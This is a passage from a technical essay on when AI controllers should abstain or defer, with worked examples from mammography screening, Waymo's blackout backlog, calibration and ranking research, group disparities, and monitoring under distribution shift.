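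| | AI group | Control group | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% | +3.0 points (+1.5 to +4.6) |

Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. That is 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, or about 1 in 7,700. The true number may be higher, because the study counted only cancers that screening found. The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on unclassified ones.

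More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always become dangerous. The rate of invasive cancers was 7.8% higher in the AI group, but the interval runs from −4.3% to +21.3%, so this increase could be due to chance.

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software with AI support, so the study was not randomised. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used that support. Radiologists used it more often on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each examination's probability of being in the AI group, given its readers and the AI's prediction, and weighted the examinations so that the two groups matched on both.

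Before weighting, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the control group had 38.4. Weighting reversed that difference and raised the gain in detection from about 8% to 17.6%. Several checks support the adjusted result. The gain stayed at 17.6% after also accounting for age, breast density and screening round, and a placebo analysis that should have found no effect found a difference of 0.8%. But the interval around that placebo result runs from −9.9% to +11.6%, so it can't exclude a moderate bias. For example, if radiologists tended to turn on the AI when they were feeling alert, the weighting would not remove the resulting bias.

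A design like this can show that a system works with many radiologists and machines under ordinary conditions, and that no large harm to detection or recall appeared. It can't establish how much of the improvement the AI caused. Randomised evidence also suggests an improvement. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) includes the Swedish trial MASAI, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without. The AI in that trial determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination.

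Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. Sossavi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 13 studies with about a million examinations. Designs in which the AI decided how many people read each examination found as many cancers as ordinary double reading, and cut recalls by 11% and initial readings by 44–70%.

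Most of those studies, like the German calculation, reused readings that radiologists had made under the old system. They assume that radiologists would read just as well if they saw only the harder cases. In the German data, removing the normal examinations would have raised the share of the remaining women with a detected cancer from 6.4 to 15.7 per 1,000. The galaxy study gives a reason to test that assumption before relying on it.

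### When every car asks at once

Radiologists can leave an examination until the afternoon, but a car in a junction needs an answer within seconds. On 20 December 2025 a blackout in San Francisco put many traffic signals out of action. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said in a statement on 23 December that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human before going ahead. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some stalled in the street while they waited.

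Staffing for the average number of requests can't prevent this. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each needs help in 1% of minutes, so that an average of ten cars request help each minute. If they need help independently, more than 20 request it in about 0.15% of minutes, so 20 reviewers who each handle one request a minute are nearly always enough. But if the same cause affects every car, all 1,000 might request help in one minute out of a hundred and none in the other 99. The average is still ten, but 20 reviewers would need 50 minutes to answer all the requests.

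A blackout lasts longer than a minute, and cars that receive an answer soon reach another dark signal. Suppose the reviewers can answer 300 requests an hour. On a normal day, each moving car asks once every ten hours, which makes at most 100 requests an hour. During a blackout, each moving car asks once an hour. If W cars are waiting, then

change in W per hour = (1,000 − W) − 300 = 700 − W

The first term is the number of new requests from cars that are still moving. If the queue starts empty, W = 700(1 − e⁻ᵗ) after t hours.

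| Time since the blackout began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 155 | 31 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 275 | 55 minutes |
| 1 hour | 442 | 88 minutes |
| 2 hours | 605 | 2 hours |
| Long run | 700 | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The queue stops growing only because most of the fleet has stopped. If the power returns after an hour, the reviewers need about two more hours to clear the backlog. A real queue could be worse, because stalled cars block junctions and make traffic harder for other cars to predict, so those cars send more requests. Waymo acknowledged that its delays had added to congestion.

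Cars in a fleet are especially likely to abstain at the same time if they all use the same model and threshold, because any unusual condition that lowers one car's selection score will lower the score of every car that encounters it. A fleet can therefore overwhelm its reviewers on one evening even if its cars very rarely request help on average. The theorems on asking for help don't address this problem, since they concern a single agent whose mentor answers immediately.

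The deferral rule should also include the loss from waiting. Suppose a reviewer's answer would reduce the expected loss by 0.02, and each minute spent stopped in the junction adds 0.004. Asking is then worthwhile only if the answer arrives within five minutes. In the example above, asking stops being worthwhile within the first few minutes of the blackout. As with the tunnel, a car that has access to the queue length should decide before it enters the junction.

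The fleet in the example would need more than three times as many reviewers to cover its worst hour, which would be expensive. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If a reviewer confirms once that the signals in a district are out, that answer can serve many cars. The cars can also handle more of these situations themselves. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could manage most dark signals, but they don't show how risky it would have been to cross without confirmation when the cars requested it. Before having its cars request confirmation less often, an operator should check how often reviewers' answers changed what the car was about to do.

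## How wrong predictability estimates make abstention fail

A detector of predictable states can make two kinds of error, which are seldom equally harmful. It can accept an unpredictable state, so the controller acts on a bad forecast, or reject a predictable one, so the controller falls back unnecessarily.

Suppose a controller encounters 1,000 states. In 300 of them the outcome is predictable, and acting causes harm with probability 0.001. In the other 700 it is unpredictable, and acting causes harm with probability 0.05. The fallback causes harm with probability 0.004 in every state. The expected number of harms is then 4.0 if the controller always falls back, 35.3 if it always acts, and 3.1 if it uses a perfect detector of predictability to act only in the predictable states.

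A real detector might accept 90% of the predictable states and some of the unpredictable ones. The table shows what happens as the share of unpredictable states it accepts grows.

| Unpredictable states accepted | All states accepted | Selective risk | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 270 | 0.0010 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 284 | 0.0034 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 305 | 0.0066 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 340 | 0.0111 | 6.4 |

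In the last row, the detector correctly classifies 90% of the states of each kind, yet the controller does much worse than one that never acts. A builder could easily miss this by comparing the controller with one that always acts instead of with the fallback, because the selective risk of 1.1% is less than a third of the 3.5% risk from acting everywhere.

To find the break-even point, let f be the share of unpredictable states that the detector accepts. Acting instead of falling back prevents 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003 harms in a predictable state and adds 0.05 − 0.004 = 0.046 in an unpredictable one. The two effects cancel when

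700 × f × 0.046 = 270 × 0.003, so f ≈ 2.5%

One wrong acceptance cancels the benefit of about 15 correct ones. At the break-even point, the selective risk equals the fallback's risk of 0.004. This equality holds whenever the fallback is equally risky on every input, so the builder can check for break-even by comparing the two risks.

Each predictable state that the detector misses adds 0.003 harms, so the 30 missed states add 0.09 in total. Loosening the threshold to recover all 30 would be worthwhile only if it admitted at most one extra unpredictable state. But missed states also reduce the detector's room for error. If it found only half of the predictable states, the break-even point would fall to 1.4%.

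Missed states matter more when the fallback is dangerous. If the fallback's risk were 0.02, the same 30 missed states would add 0.57 harms, and the controller could wrongly accept up to 24% of the unpredictable states before acting became worse than falling back. These figures include only harm, not the benefit of acting that is lost with each missed state.

The break-even point also depends on how common predictable states are. If only 100 of the 1,000 states were predictable, the break-even point would fall to about 0.65%. A detector that accepts 2% of unpredictable states would then raise the total harm to 4.6, even though its error rates are the same as before.

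### Overconfidence and misranking

Moving the threshold can repair some detector errors, such as estimates that are all too low by the same factor. Suppose the score is an estimated probability of harm, and the controller acts when the estimate is below the fallback's probability of 0.004. If every estimate is 20 times too low, predictable states get 0.00005 and unpredictable ones get 0.0025, so the controller acts everywhere and causes 35.3 harms. But the score still ranks the states perfectly, so lowering the threshold to 0.0002 separates the two kinds and reduces the total to 3.1. A builder can find such a threshold using held-out data.

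Changing the threshold can't fix a score that ranks states in the wrong order. Suppose 70 unpredictable states look exactly like the 270 predictable ones that the detector accepts, so all 340 get the same score. The controller can then only accept them all, which causes 6.4 harms, or reject them all, which causes 4.0.

Calibration still helps in this case. The correct estimate for the 340 states is 0.011, which is above the fallback's risk, so a controller with a calibrated score would fall back every time. Calibration can keep a controller from doing worse than its fallback, but to do better, the controller's score must also separate safe states from dangerous ones.

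### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a selective classifier with an oracle that accepts every right prediction before any wrong one. If a is the accuracy without abstention, the oracle's accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

The selective-classification gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's accuracy at the same coverage. In the first section's example, the predictor gets six of ten forecasts right, so its accuracy at full coverage, a, is 60%. At 40% coverage, the oracle is always right and the predictor is right 75% of the time, so the gap is 25 percentage points. At 80% coverage, the predictor has accepted all six right forecasts, so it matches the oracle's accuracy of 75% and the gap is zero.

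When outcomes are partly random, no real score can match the oracle. Rabanser and Papernot therefore define a separate term for the accuracy lost through ranking alone. Let η(x) be the true probability that the prediction in state x is right. Then

ranking term = (average η in the best share c of states) − (average η in the accepted states)

In the two-state example, suppose a decision is "right" if the action causes no harm. The detector that wrongly accepts 2% of unpredictable states accepts 284 states in total, with a risk of 0.0034. The best 284 states are all predictable and have a risk of 0.001. The detector's gap from zero risk is therefore 0.0034. Ranking accounts for 0.0024 of this gap, and chance accounts for the remaining 0.001.

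The paper's upper bound on the gap is the sum of the ranking term and terms for noise, the model's limitations and the size of the test set. The term for the model's limitations is faulty as printed. With two classes, 0 and 1, it averages the absolute difference between the probability that the prediction is right and the probability that the class is 1. If a prediction of class 0 is certain to be right, these probabilities are 1 and 0, so the difference is 1, the maximum. For a prediction of class 1, the two probabilities are always equal, so the difference is 0 even if the prediction is certain to be wrong.

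As a result, the bound can fail. Suppose a model always predicts class 1 and has a 30% chance of being right in every state. At 30% coverage the gap is 70 points, but with unlimited test data the printed terms add up to only 30. Replacing the faulty term with the accuracy lost relative to the best possible prediction fixes the bound. But the new term and the noise term then bound the gap without the ranking term, so the sum doesn't measure how much each cause contributes. The error doesn't affect the definitions of the gap and the ranking term, or the experiments, which measure the gap directly.

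Rabanser and Papernot tested whether better calibration closes the gap on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, using the highest class probability as the score. They applied temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant to improve calibration, and also tried averaging five separately trained networks. The figures in the table come from Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes the same experiment. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and observed accuracy, and the gap is averaged over all coverages.

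| Network | Score | Calibration error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Original | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| Small network | Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Small network | Average of five | 0.019 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | Original | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18 | Temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18 | Average of five | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Original | 0.066 | 0.031 |
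| WideResNet-50 | Temperature scaling | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| WideResNet-50 | Average of five | 0.030 | 0.026 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed about 94% of the calibration error but about 1% of the gap. Averaging five networks reduced the gap by about a quarter, but averaging also changes the predictions themselves, so better ranking may not explain the whole reduction.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence. In an example from the paper, the top class probabilities for two cases are 0.576 and 0.512, but dividing the raw outputs by 3 changes them to 0.411 and 0.428. Judging by the table, such swaps seem to make little difference in practice. Other calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for instance, gives the same score to every case within a range, so the system can only choose among those cases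 at random.

A large gap can come from noisy cases, so it does not prove that the score is bad. When Rabanser and Papernot tested a small language model on multiple-choice questions, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. To look for misranking, a builder can train a second model to predict the first one's errors. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's confidence does, the score is missing useful information. On CIFAR-100, this test showed large possible gains for the original and temperature-scaled scores but almost none for the average of five networks. The paper compares squared errors, which also depend on calibration, so a builder should also compare how well the two scores rank the cases.

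### When a stricter threshold increases errors

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which raising the threshold never lowers accuracy. For any two thresholds a < b, the system must be no more accurate on cases that score between a and b than on cases that score b or higher.

Accuracy at threshold a is a weighted average of the accuracy on cases scoring between a and b and the accuracy on cases scoring above b. Raising the threshold to b drops the lower-scoring group, which reduces accuracy exactly when that group was the more accurate of the two.

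The ten forecasts break this condition. The two that score 0.65 and 0.70 are both right, but one of the four that score 0.80 or higher is wrong, so raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.80 increased the selective risk. Doku calls such a range of scores an inversion zone and recommends looking for one in held-out data before deployment, by grouping cases by score and comparing the groups' accuracy.

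An experiment with film ratings shows how inversions can arise. Doku trained a model on the earlier ratings from a set of 100,000 and tested it on the later ones. The main selection score was the number of past ratings by the user or the number for the film, whichever was smaller. The table gives the typical error after rejecting the lowest-scoring predictions.

| Score | None rejected | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
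|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of past ratings | 1.027 | 1.023 | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.034 | 1.035 |
| Random | 1.027 | 1.028 | 1.026 | 1.024 | 1.025 | 1.028 |
| How recent and frequent the ratings are | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Agreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.014 | 1.008 | 1.003 | 1.004 | 1.001 |

With the first score, rejecting a quarter of the predictions left a larger error than rejecting none. The number of past ratings measures how much data the model has, but not whether a user's taste has since changed. In a separate test on users absent from the training data, lack of data was the main problem, and rejecting the films with the fewest ratings reduced the error at every step, from 1.057 to 1.012.

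The increase from 1.021 to 1.035 is several times larger than the fluctuations under random rejection, so it is probably real, but it is small. Doku acknowledges that the evidence for this kind of failure comes mainly from one dataset. In a test on hospital records, accuracy rose with every increase in the threshold.

Updating the thresholds did not help. Doku split the later ratings into four blocks and reset the thresholds for each block using the previous one. With 15% of predictions rejected, the average error was 1.032 with updated thresholds and 1.028 with fixed ones. All of this difference came from the first block, which had no earlier block to set its thresholds. In the other three, the two methods gave almost identical errors, as expected if the ranking itself was wrong.

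A better confidence score can sometimes remove an inversion without new information. In online advertising data, Doku first combined several features into a score by hand. Purchases were more common in the low-confidence group (9.3%) than in the medium-confidence group (6.9%). A simple statistical model fitted to the same features ordered all the groups correctly.

Even a threshold that never lowers accuracy can be too strict for a controller. Suppose the detector in the two-state example accepts 270 predictable states and no others. If a stricter threshold halves that number, the selective risk stays at 0.001, but the total expected harm rises from 3.2 to 3.6 because the controller uses a riskier fallback in the 135 states the detector now rejects.

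### Errors concentrated in some groups

Raising the threshold can also improve average accuracy while lowering accuracy on one group of cases. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right answer. In one dataset, models had to identify fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

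Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but on a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell in the worst group, where the model was wrong more often when it was more confident. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The worst group's error rate therefore went from about 1.5 times the next-worst group's to five times.

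To explain these results, Jones and colleagues give each case a signed margin, which is the model's confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. At a threshold τ, the model accepts right answers with margins of at least τ and wrong answers with margins of −τ or below. If a group's margins follow any of a broad class of symmetric distributions, including the normal distribution, raising τ improves accuracy on that group when the model would be right more than half the time without abstaining, and worsens it when the model would be right less than half the time.

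Suppose the margins in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 1.5 in a common group and −0.5 in a rare one. The table shows the effect of a threshold of 1.

| Group | Share of cases | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage | Accuracy with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| Rare | 5% | 31% | 38% | 18% |
| All cases | 100% | 90% | 68% | 97% |

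A builder who checked only the last row would conclude that abstention works well.

A controller that is right more than half the time in every kind of state can have a milder version of this problem. Jones and colleagues compare each classifier with a reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers overall but chooses them without regard to group. If two groups' margins have the same shape and differ only in their average, then for many common shapes the worse group is never more accurate than it would be under the reference. So abstention can help the worst group least even when it helps every group.

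Training the model to minimise its loss in the worst group greatly reduced the problem in the experiments, and abstention then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy. But this method requires every training example to be labelled with its group. A builder might label junctions and roundabouts in advance but overlook the combination of low sun and a wet road.

Changing the selection score is a less reliable remedy. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, they set a single threshold for about 80% coverage. When they used the margin between the two highest outputs as the score, coverage in the least-covered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. Swapping the backgrounds changed the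 margin, so the score depended on the background as well as the bird.

Using the highest raw output instead reduced these differences to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second set of photographs, with 60 categories in six contexts, the same change raised the error in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Sahoo and colleagues also made coverage more even by adding random noise to the margin, which makes the margin less informative. For one model on the second set, the new score was no better than the noisy margin. Comparison with a noisy margin is a useful check on any score meant to make coverage more even.

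Uneven coverage across groups can be appropriate. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines models that predict how students will answer mathematics questions. At 80% coverage, the abstention rate was 19–22% for every gender category, but 22–29% for older year groups and 15–18% for younger ones, probably because older students get harder questions, according to the paper. A safety controller should also abstain more where acting is riskier, so the builder has to compare both coverage and harm across groups.

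Rare groups are another problem because models have less data on them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen existing disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abstaining only when there is enough evidence to rule out every fixed answer for a group, so that small groups are not penalised for their size. This rule may suit decisions about people, but it is a poor one for safety controllers, where having little data is a good reason to abstain.

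### Why selected estimates are too optimistic

Choosing the states that look safest tends to select states whose risk the detector has underestimated. In the two-state example, every unpredictable state has a true risk of 0.05. If the controller acts only when the estimated risk is below 0.004, the estimate for each unpredictable state it accepts is more than 12.5 times too low. This holds even if the errors average zero over all 700 unpredictable states.

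The general effect is called the optimizer's curse, a term that *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to Smith and Winkler (2006). *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a proposed change would make a system worse by an amount e, and the measurement error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation e. About 16% of such changes will appear to be improvements. If the developer accepts only those, they will appear to improve the system by about 0.53e on average, which overestimates their true effect by about 1.53e.

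The bias grows with the number of options. For example, a planner might choose the action with the lowest estimated risk from ten that are equally risky. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation corresponding to a factor of 2, the chosen action's true risk will typically be about 2.9 times its estimate.

A builder can reduce this bias by moving each estimate towards the average. The right amount depends on how much of the variation in the estimates is noise. If half of it is noise, and the true risks and the noise are both normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, each estimate should move halfway to the average on that scale. With a typical risk of 0.01, an estimate of 0.0001 would become 0.001.

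This adjustment is a form of calibration, and choosing states by well-calibrated estimates introduces no bias. But a model can be calibrated on its past data and still be wrong about the actions a planner chooses. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate and calibrated, the historical data come from randomly assigned treatments, and separate data are used to choose and evaluate the treatment. The model still predicts a large benefit from the chosen treatment, whose real benefit is zero. The optimizer picks a treatment with little data, where the model's errors hardly affect its average accuracy.

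A planner can exploit a guardrail's underestimates of harm, like those in the bandit experiment, in the same way. The builder can avoid relying on the estimates by counting actual harms among accepted cases, as long as the cases are new and come from the planner they intend to deploy.

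## Testing and monitoring when conditions change

A count of harms applies only to the conditions in which it was made. Distribution shift occurs when the conditions in use differ from those in which a system was calibrated, such as during its first winter or when a new kind of fault appears. Guarantees from a one-time calibration don't cover such a change, so the builder has to measure how the whole system behaves under shift, first in tests and then in use.

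### Abstention under shift

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into numerical features. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features using clean satellite and aerial images, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean images, dropping the least confident 10% of predictions made the rest more accurate. This gain shrank to about zero as severity rose and turned slightly negative for the most overconfident encoders.

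Some of this decline follows from lower accuracy alone. Mean accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% under cloud of severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. With a perfect ranking, dropping the lowest-ranked tenth of cases raises accuracy by 9.3 percentage points when it starts at 84%, but by only 1.7 when it starts at 15%. But confidence also became a worse guide to errors. On average, the system answered 9.9% of test images wrongly with confidence above 90% and with features that had moved more than the median amount. Dropping the least confident tenth of cases will rarely remove such errors.

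Certified error limits can also fail when conditions change. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, choose answers from lists of options. They certified most of their thresholds for accepting answers with *Learn then Test*, using familiar tasks and, for some rules, two extra tasks that stood in for future shifts. They then applied the thresholds in nine shifted settings, such as sorting bank customers' requests into 77 types. With three training runs, this made 27 tests per model. The table shows how many tests exceeded the limit of 10% wrong answers among those accepted.

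| Rule for accepting an answer | Smaller model: violations | Smaller model: answered | Larger model: violations | Larger model: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, certified threshold | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Conformal set contains only one answer | 14 | 54% | 9 | 74% |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| Full method | 4 | 33% | 6 | 60% |
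| Full method's score, stricter of two thresholds everywhere | 3 | 33% | 2 | 53% |

The full method adds further signals to the learned score and can apply a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs. Even without shift, each certificate has up to a 10% chance of failing, so two or three violations in 27 would not be surprising, but there were 15. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on the highest class probability does not transfer between tasks with very different numbers of options. The learned score takes that number into account. The conformal rule was not designed to limit the risk among accepted answers. The rule in the last row looks best, but the researchers found it only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

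With a limit of 5%, the full method had no violations, but only because it answered none of the shifted questions with the smaller model and 1.4% of them with the larger one. In another test, the researchers removed the right option from each list, so every answer was wrong, but the full method still answered about 60% of the questions.

Milder shifts can leave a threshold intact. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames per video and then with 6. The median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track the available evidence.

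The other results are less alarming. Without abstention, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so a large drop in confidence wasn't warranted. With a threshold of 0.71, the error rate among accepted answers barely changed (9.4% and 9.3%) while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, as a builder would want. This threshold would also have rejected the wrong answer in Ortiz's main example of overconfidence, which had a confidence of 0.70. A score computed from the model's answer probabilities responded less. When the model received frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, but the average score fell only from 0.87 to 0.86.

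The severity of a shift matters when a system predicts quantities. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods meant to produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. Under a hard shift, the new cases lay beyond the training range or came from a new regime, such as concrete older than any in the training data. The intervals from the 11 methods that always gave one contained the true value only 40–75% of the time on average. Under a soft shift, the new cases overlapped with the training data but were concentrated at one end of the range, and coverage in the worst subgroup was 5–10 percentage points below the average.

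### Why confidence can stay high

In most of these failures, the confidence score came from the same model whose predictions had become wrong. An image classifier, for example, multiplies an image's features by fixed weights and does not check whether the image resembles those used in training. If cloud hides the details that distinguish a field from a lake, and the remaining features resemble those of a typical lake, the classifier gives "lake" a high probability.

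Lehmann and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. Damage to the images changed the features less in encoders trained on satellite images than in those trained on ordinary photographs, and the satellite encoders made confident errors of the kind described above on 14% of images, against 6% for the others. This is only a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its features changed little.

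Common fixes did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images left the satellite encoders' calibration error at 0.40 under severity-3 cloud. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat, but all five used the same features and so shared any error in those features. A Gaussian-process classifier, which also estimates uncertainty about its fitted function, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

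### Signals from outside the score

A separate check could measure how far a new input is from familiar ones. Evidence suggests that this works better for detecting a change in conditions than for identifying individual errors.

Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* includes no tests under distribution shift. On ordinary photographs, it combined two measures of confidence with the distance from an image's features to the average features of the predicted class. When the distance was added, the probability that a randomly chosen error ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer fell from 0.924 to 0.881. With 250 calibration images, the combined score could not meet a 5% risk limit at any threshold, while confidence alone met it at 71% coverage. More sophisticated distance measures might do better.

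Under shift, distance alone ranked the language models' errors at close to chance level (0.54 and 0.50 on the same measure). When Saeed and colleagues included distance in the selection score, total violations across three risk limits rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. They explain that some unfamiliar questions were easy, and that the models gave confident wrong answers to some questions that looked familiar.

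Distance was much more useful for monitoring a stream of questions. The researchers tested streams of 200 familiar questions followed by 200 shifted ones. A running total of distances raised an alarm in at least 97% of streams when the subject changed or requests of a new kind appeared, usually within about a dozen questions. It almost never detected a change in how common each right answer was, because every question still looked normal. A test that compared how often the model gave each answer with the usual rate detected this change in 95–99% of streams, after about 36 questions. But this test also raised false alarms in 6% of unshifted streams for one model and 10% for the other, above the intended 5%.

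An alarm helps only if the response to it works. After an alarm, the system switched to a stricter threshold. On general-knowledge questions, this cut the share of streams that broke the 10% limit from 98% to 44% with the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one. On one set of customer requests, the share rose from 20% to 38% with the smaller model, because it answered fewer requests but no more accurately.

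The twelfth method that Lawal and colleagues tested also compares inputs, by training a classifier to tell new ones from old ones. It gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new case. If too few do, it returns an infinitely wide interval, which amounts to abstaining. It abstained on 98% of cases in the five datasets where inputs went beyond the training range. That may be the right response, but it leaves almost every case to the fallback. When the method did give intervals for old concrete, they contained the true strength only 67% of the time.

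In the other two datasets, the inputs looked familiar but their relation to the outcome had changed. A new engine fault caused the change in one, and winter conditions and ageing sensors caused it in the other. Comparing inputs cannot reliably detect this kind of shift, so a monitor also has to check outcomes.

### What the area under the curve leaves out

Researchers often summarise a selective system with the area under its risk-coverage curve (AURC). With N cases in order of score and R_k the selective risk among the first k,

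AURC = (1/N) × Σ R_k

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) uses the marginal risk instead, so it divides the number of errors by all N cases:

AUGRC = (1/N) × Σ (errors among the first k) / N

For the ten forecasts in the first section, the AURC is 0.19 and the AUGRC is 0.14.

In a test of 1,000 cases, an error at the very top of the ranking adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as one in the middle, but only twice as much to the AUGRC. A few unlucky errors at the top can therefore dominate the AURC. The AUGRC is less sensitive to them, but it can hide the errors that matter most when a controller acts only on its highest scores.

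AURC and AUGRC also include coverages that the controller will never use. Suppose that two systems each make three errors in ten cases, ranked from most to least confident. System A's errors rank fifth, ninth and tenth, and system B's rank sixth, seventh and eighth. System A has better AURC (0.12 against 0.15) and AUGRC (0.09 against 0.12). But at 50% coverage, system A makes one error in its five accepted cases and system B makes none.

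The same issue arises with real data. In *ShiftGuard*, adding distance to the two confidence measures raised the AURC by 59%. Accepted errors rose from 8 to 34 at 50% coverage, but only from 282 to 286 at 90% coverage. The builder should therefore report risk at the coverage the controller will use.

Both areas also grow when the model becomes less accurate, even if it still ranks its errors equally well. To correct for this, Lehmann and colleagues subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking, which gives the excess AURC. But this measure can be misleading when accuracy is very low. A random ranking has an excess AURC of −a ln a, where a is the accuracy. This is largest at a = 37% and falls to zero as a does. Under sensor noise, the average excess AURC began to fall once accuracy had dropped to 29%, although the ranking had not recovered.

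Dividing by the random value makes the results clearer. The random-ranking figures are approximate because they use the average accuracy of all the encoders.

| Conditions | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Excess AURC, random ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.15 | 26% |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.37 | 51% |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.28 | 71% |

The excess AURC barely changes between the last two rows, but the ranking moves much closer to random.

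### A test for a selective controller

A test that avoids these problems could follow five steps:

1. Set the threshold on calibration data and freeze it.
2. Collect cases with several kinds of shift at several severities, including some in which the inputs look normal but the outcomes have changed. Keep all the data from one vehicle or machine on the same side of the split between calibration and test data.
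3. For each type of state and each severity, record the coverage, the risk among accepted cases and the harm under the fallback.
4. Count the harms in states that the detector labelled predictable, and calculate a binomial upper bound on their rate.
5. Compare the total harm with that of a controller that always falls back, and with that of one that accepts the same number of cases at random.

Good results under the original conditions are not enough to choose between versions of a system. Lawal and colleagues found that gains from tuning on the original data predicted improvement under soft shift but were almost unrelated to improvement under hard shift (rank correlation 0.04).

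The next table shows invented results for 10,000 situations in each condition.

| Condition | Accepted | Harms, accepted cases | Harms, fallback cases | Total | Total if always falling back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,000 | 7 | 12 | 19 | 40 |
| Moderate shift | 5,000 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Severe shift | 4,000 | 80 | 36 | 116 | 60 |

The controller abstains more as conditions worsen, but under severe shift it still causes almost twice as much harm as always falling back, and the fallback itself has become riskier. Averaging across conditions can hide this. If 2% of the test cases came from the severe condition and the rest from the original one, the controller would cause about 21 harms per 10,000 situations, compared with 40 for always falling back.

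### Auditing accepted cases

Tests can't include every future change, so the operator also has to check outcomes during use. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a controller that picks recent cases at random, obtains their correct answers and computes an upper bound on the recent risk. The system keeps running if the bound is within the limit; otherwise it abstains or hands over, and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version.

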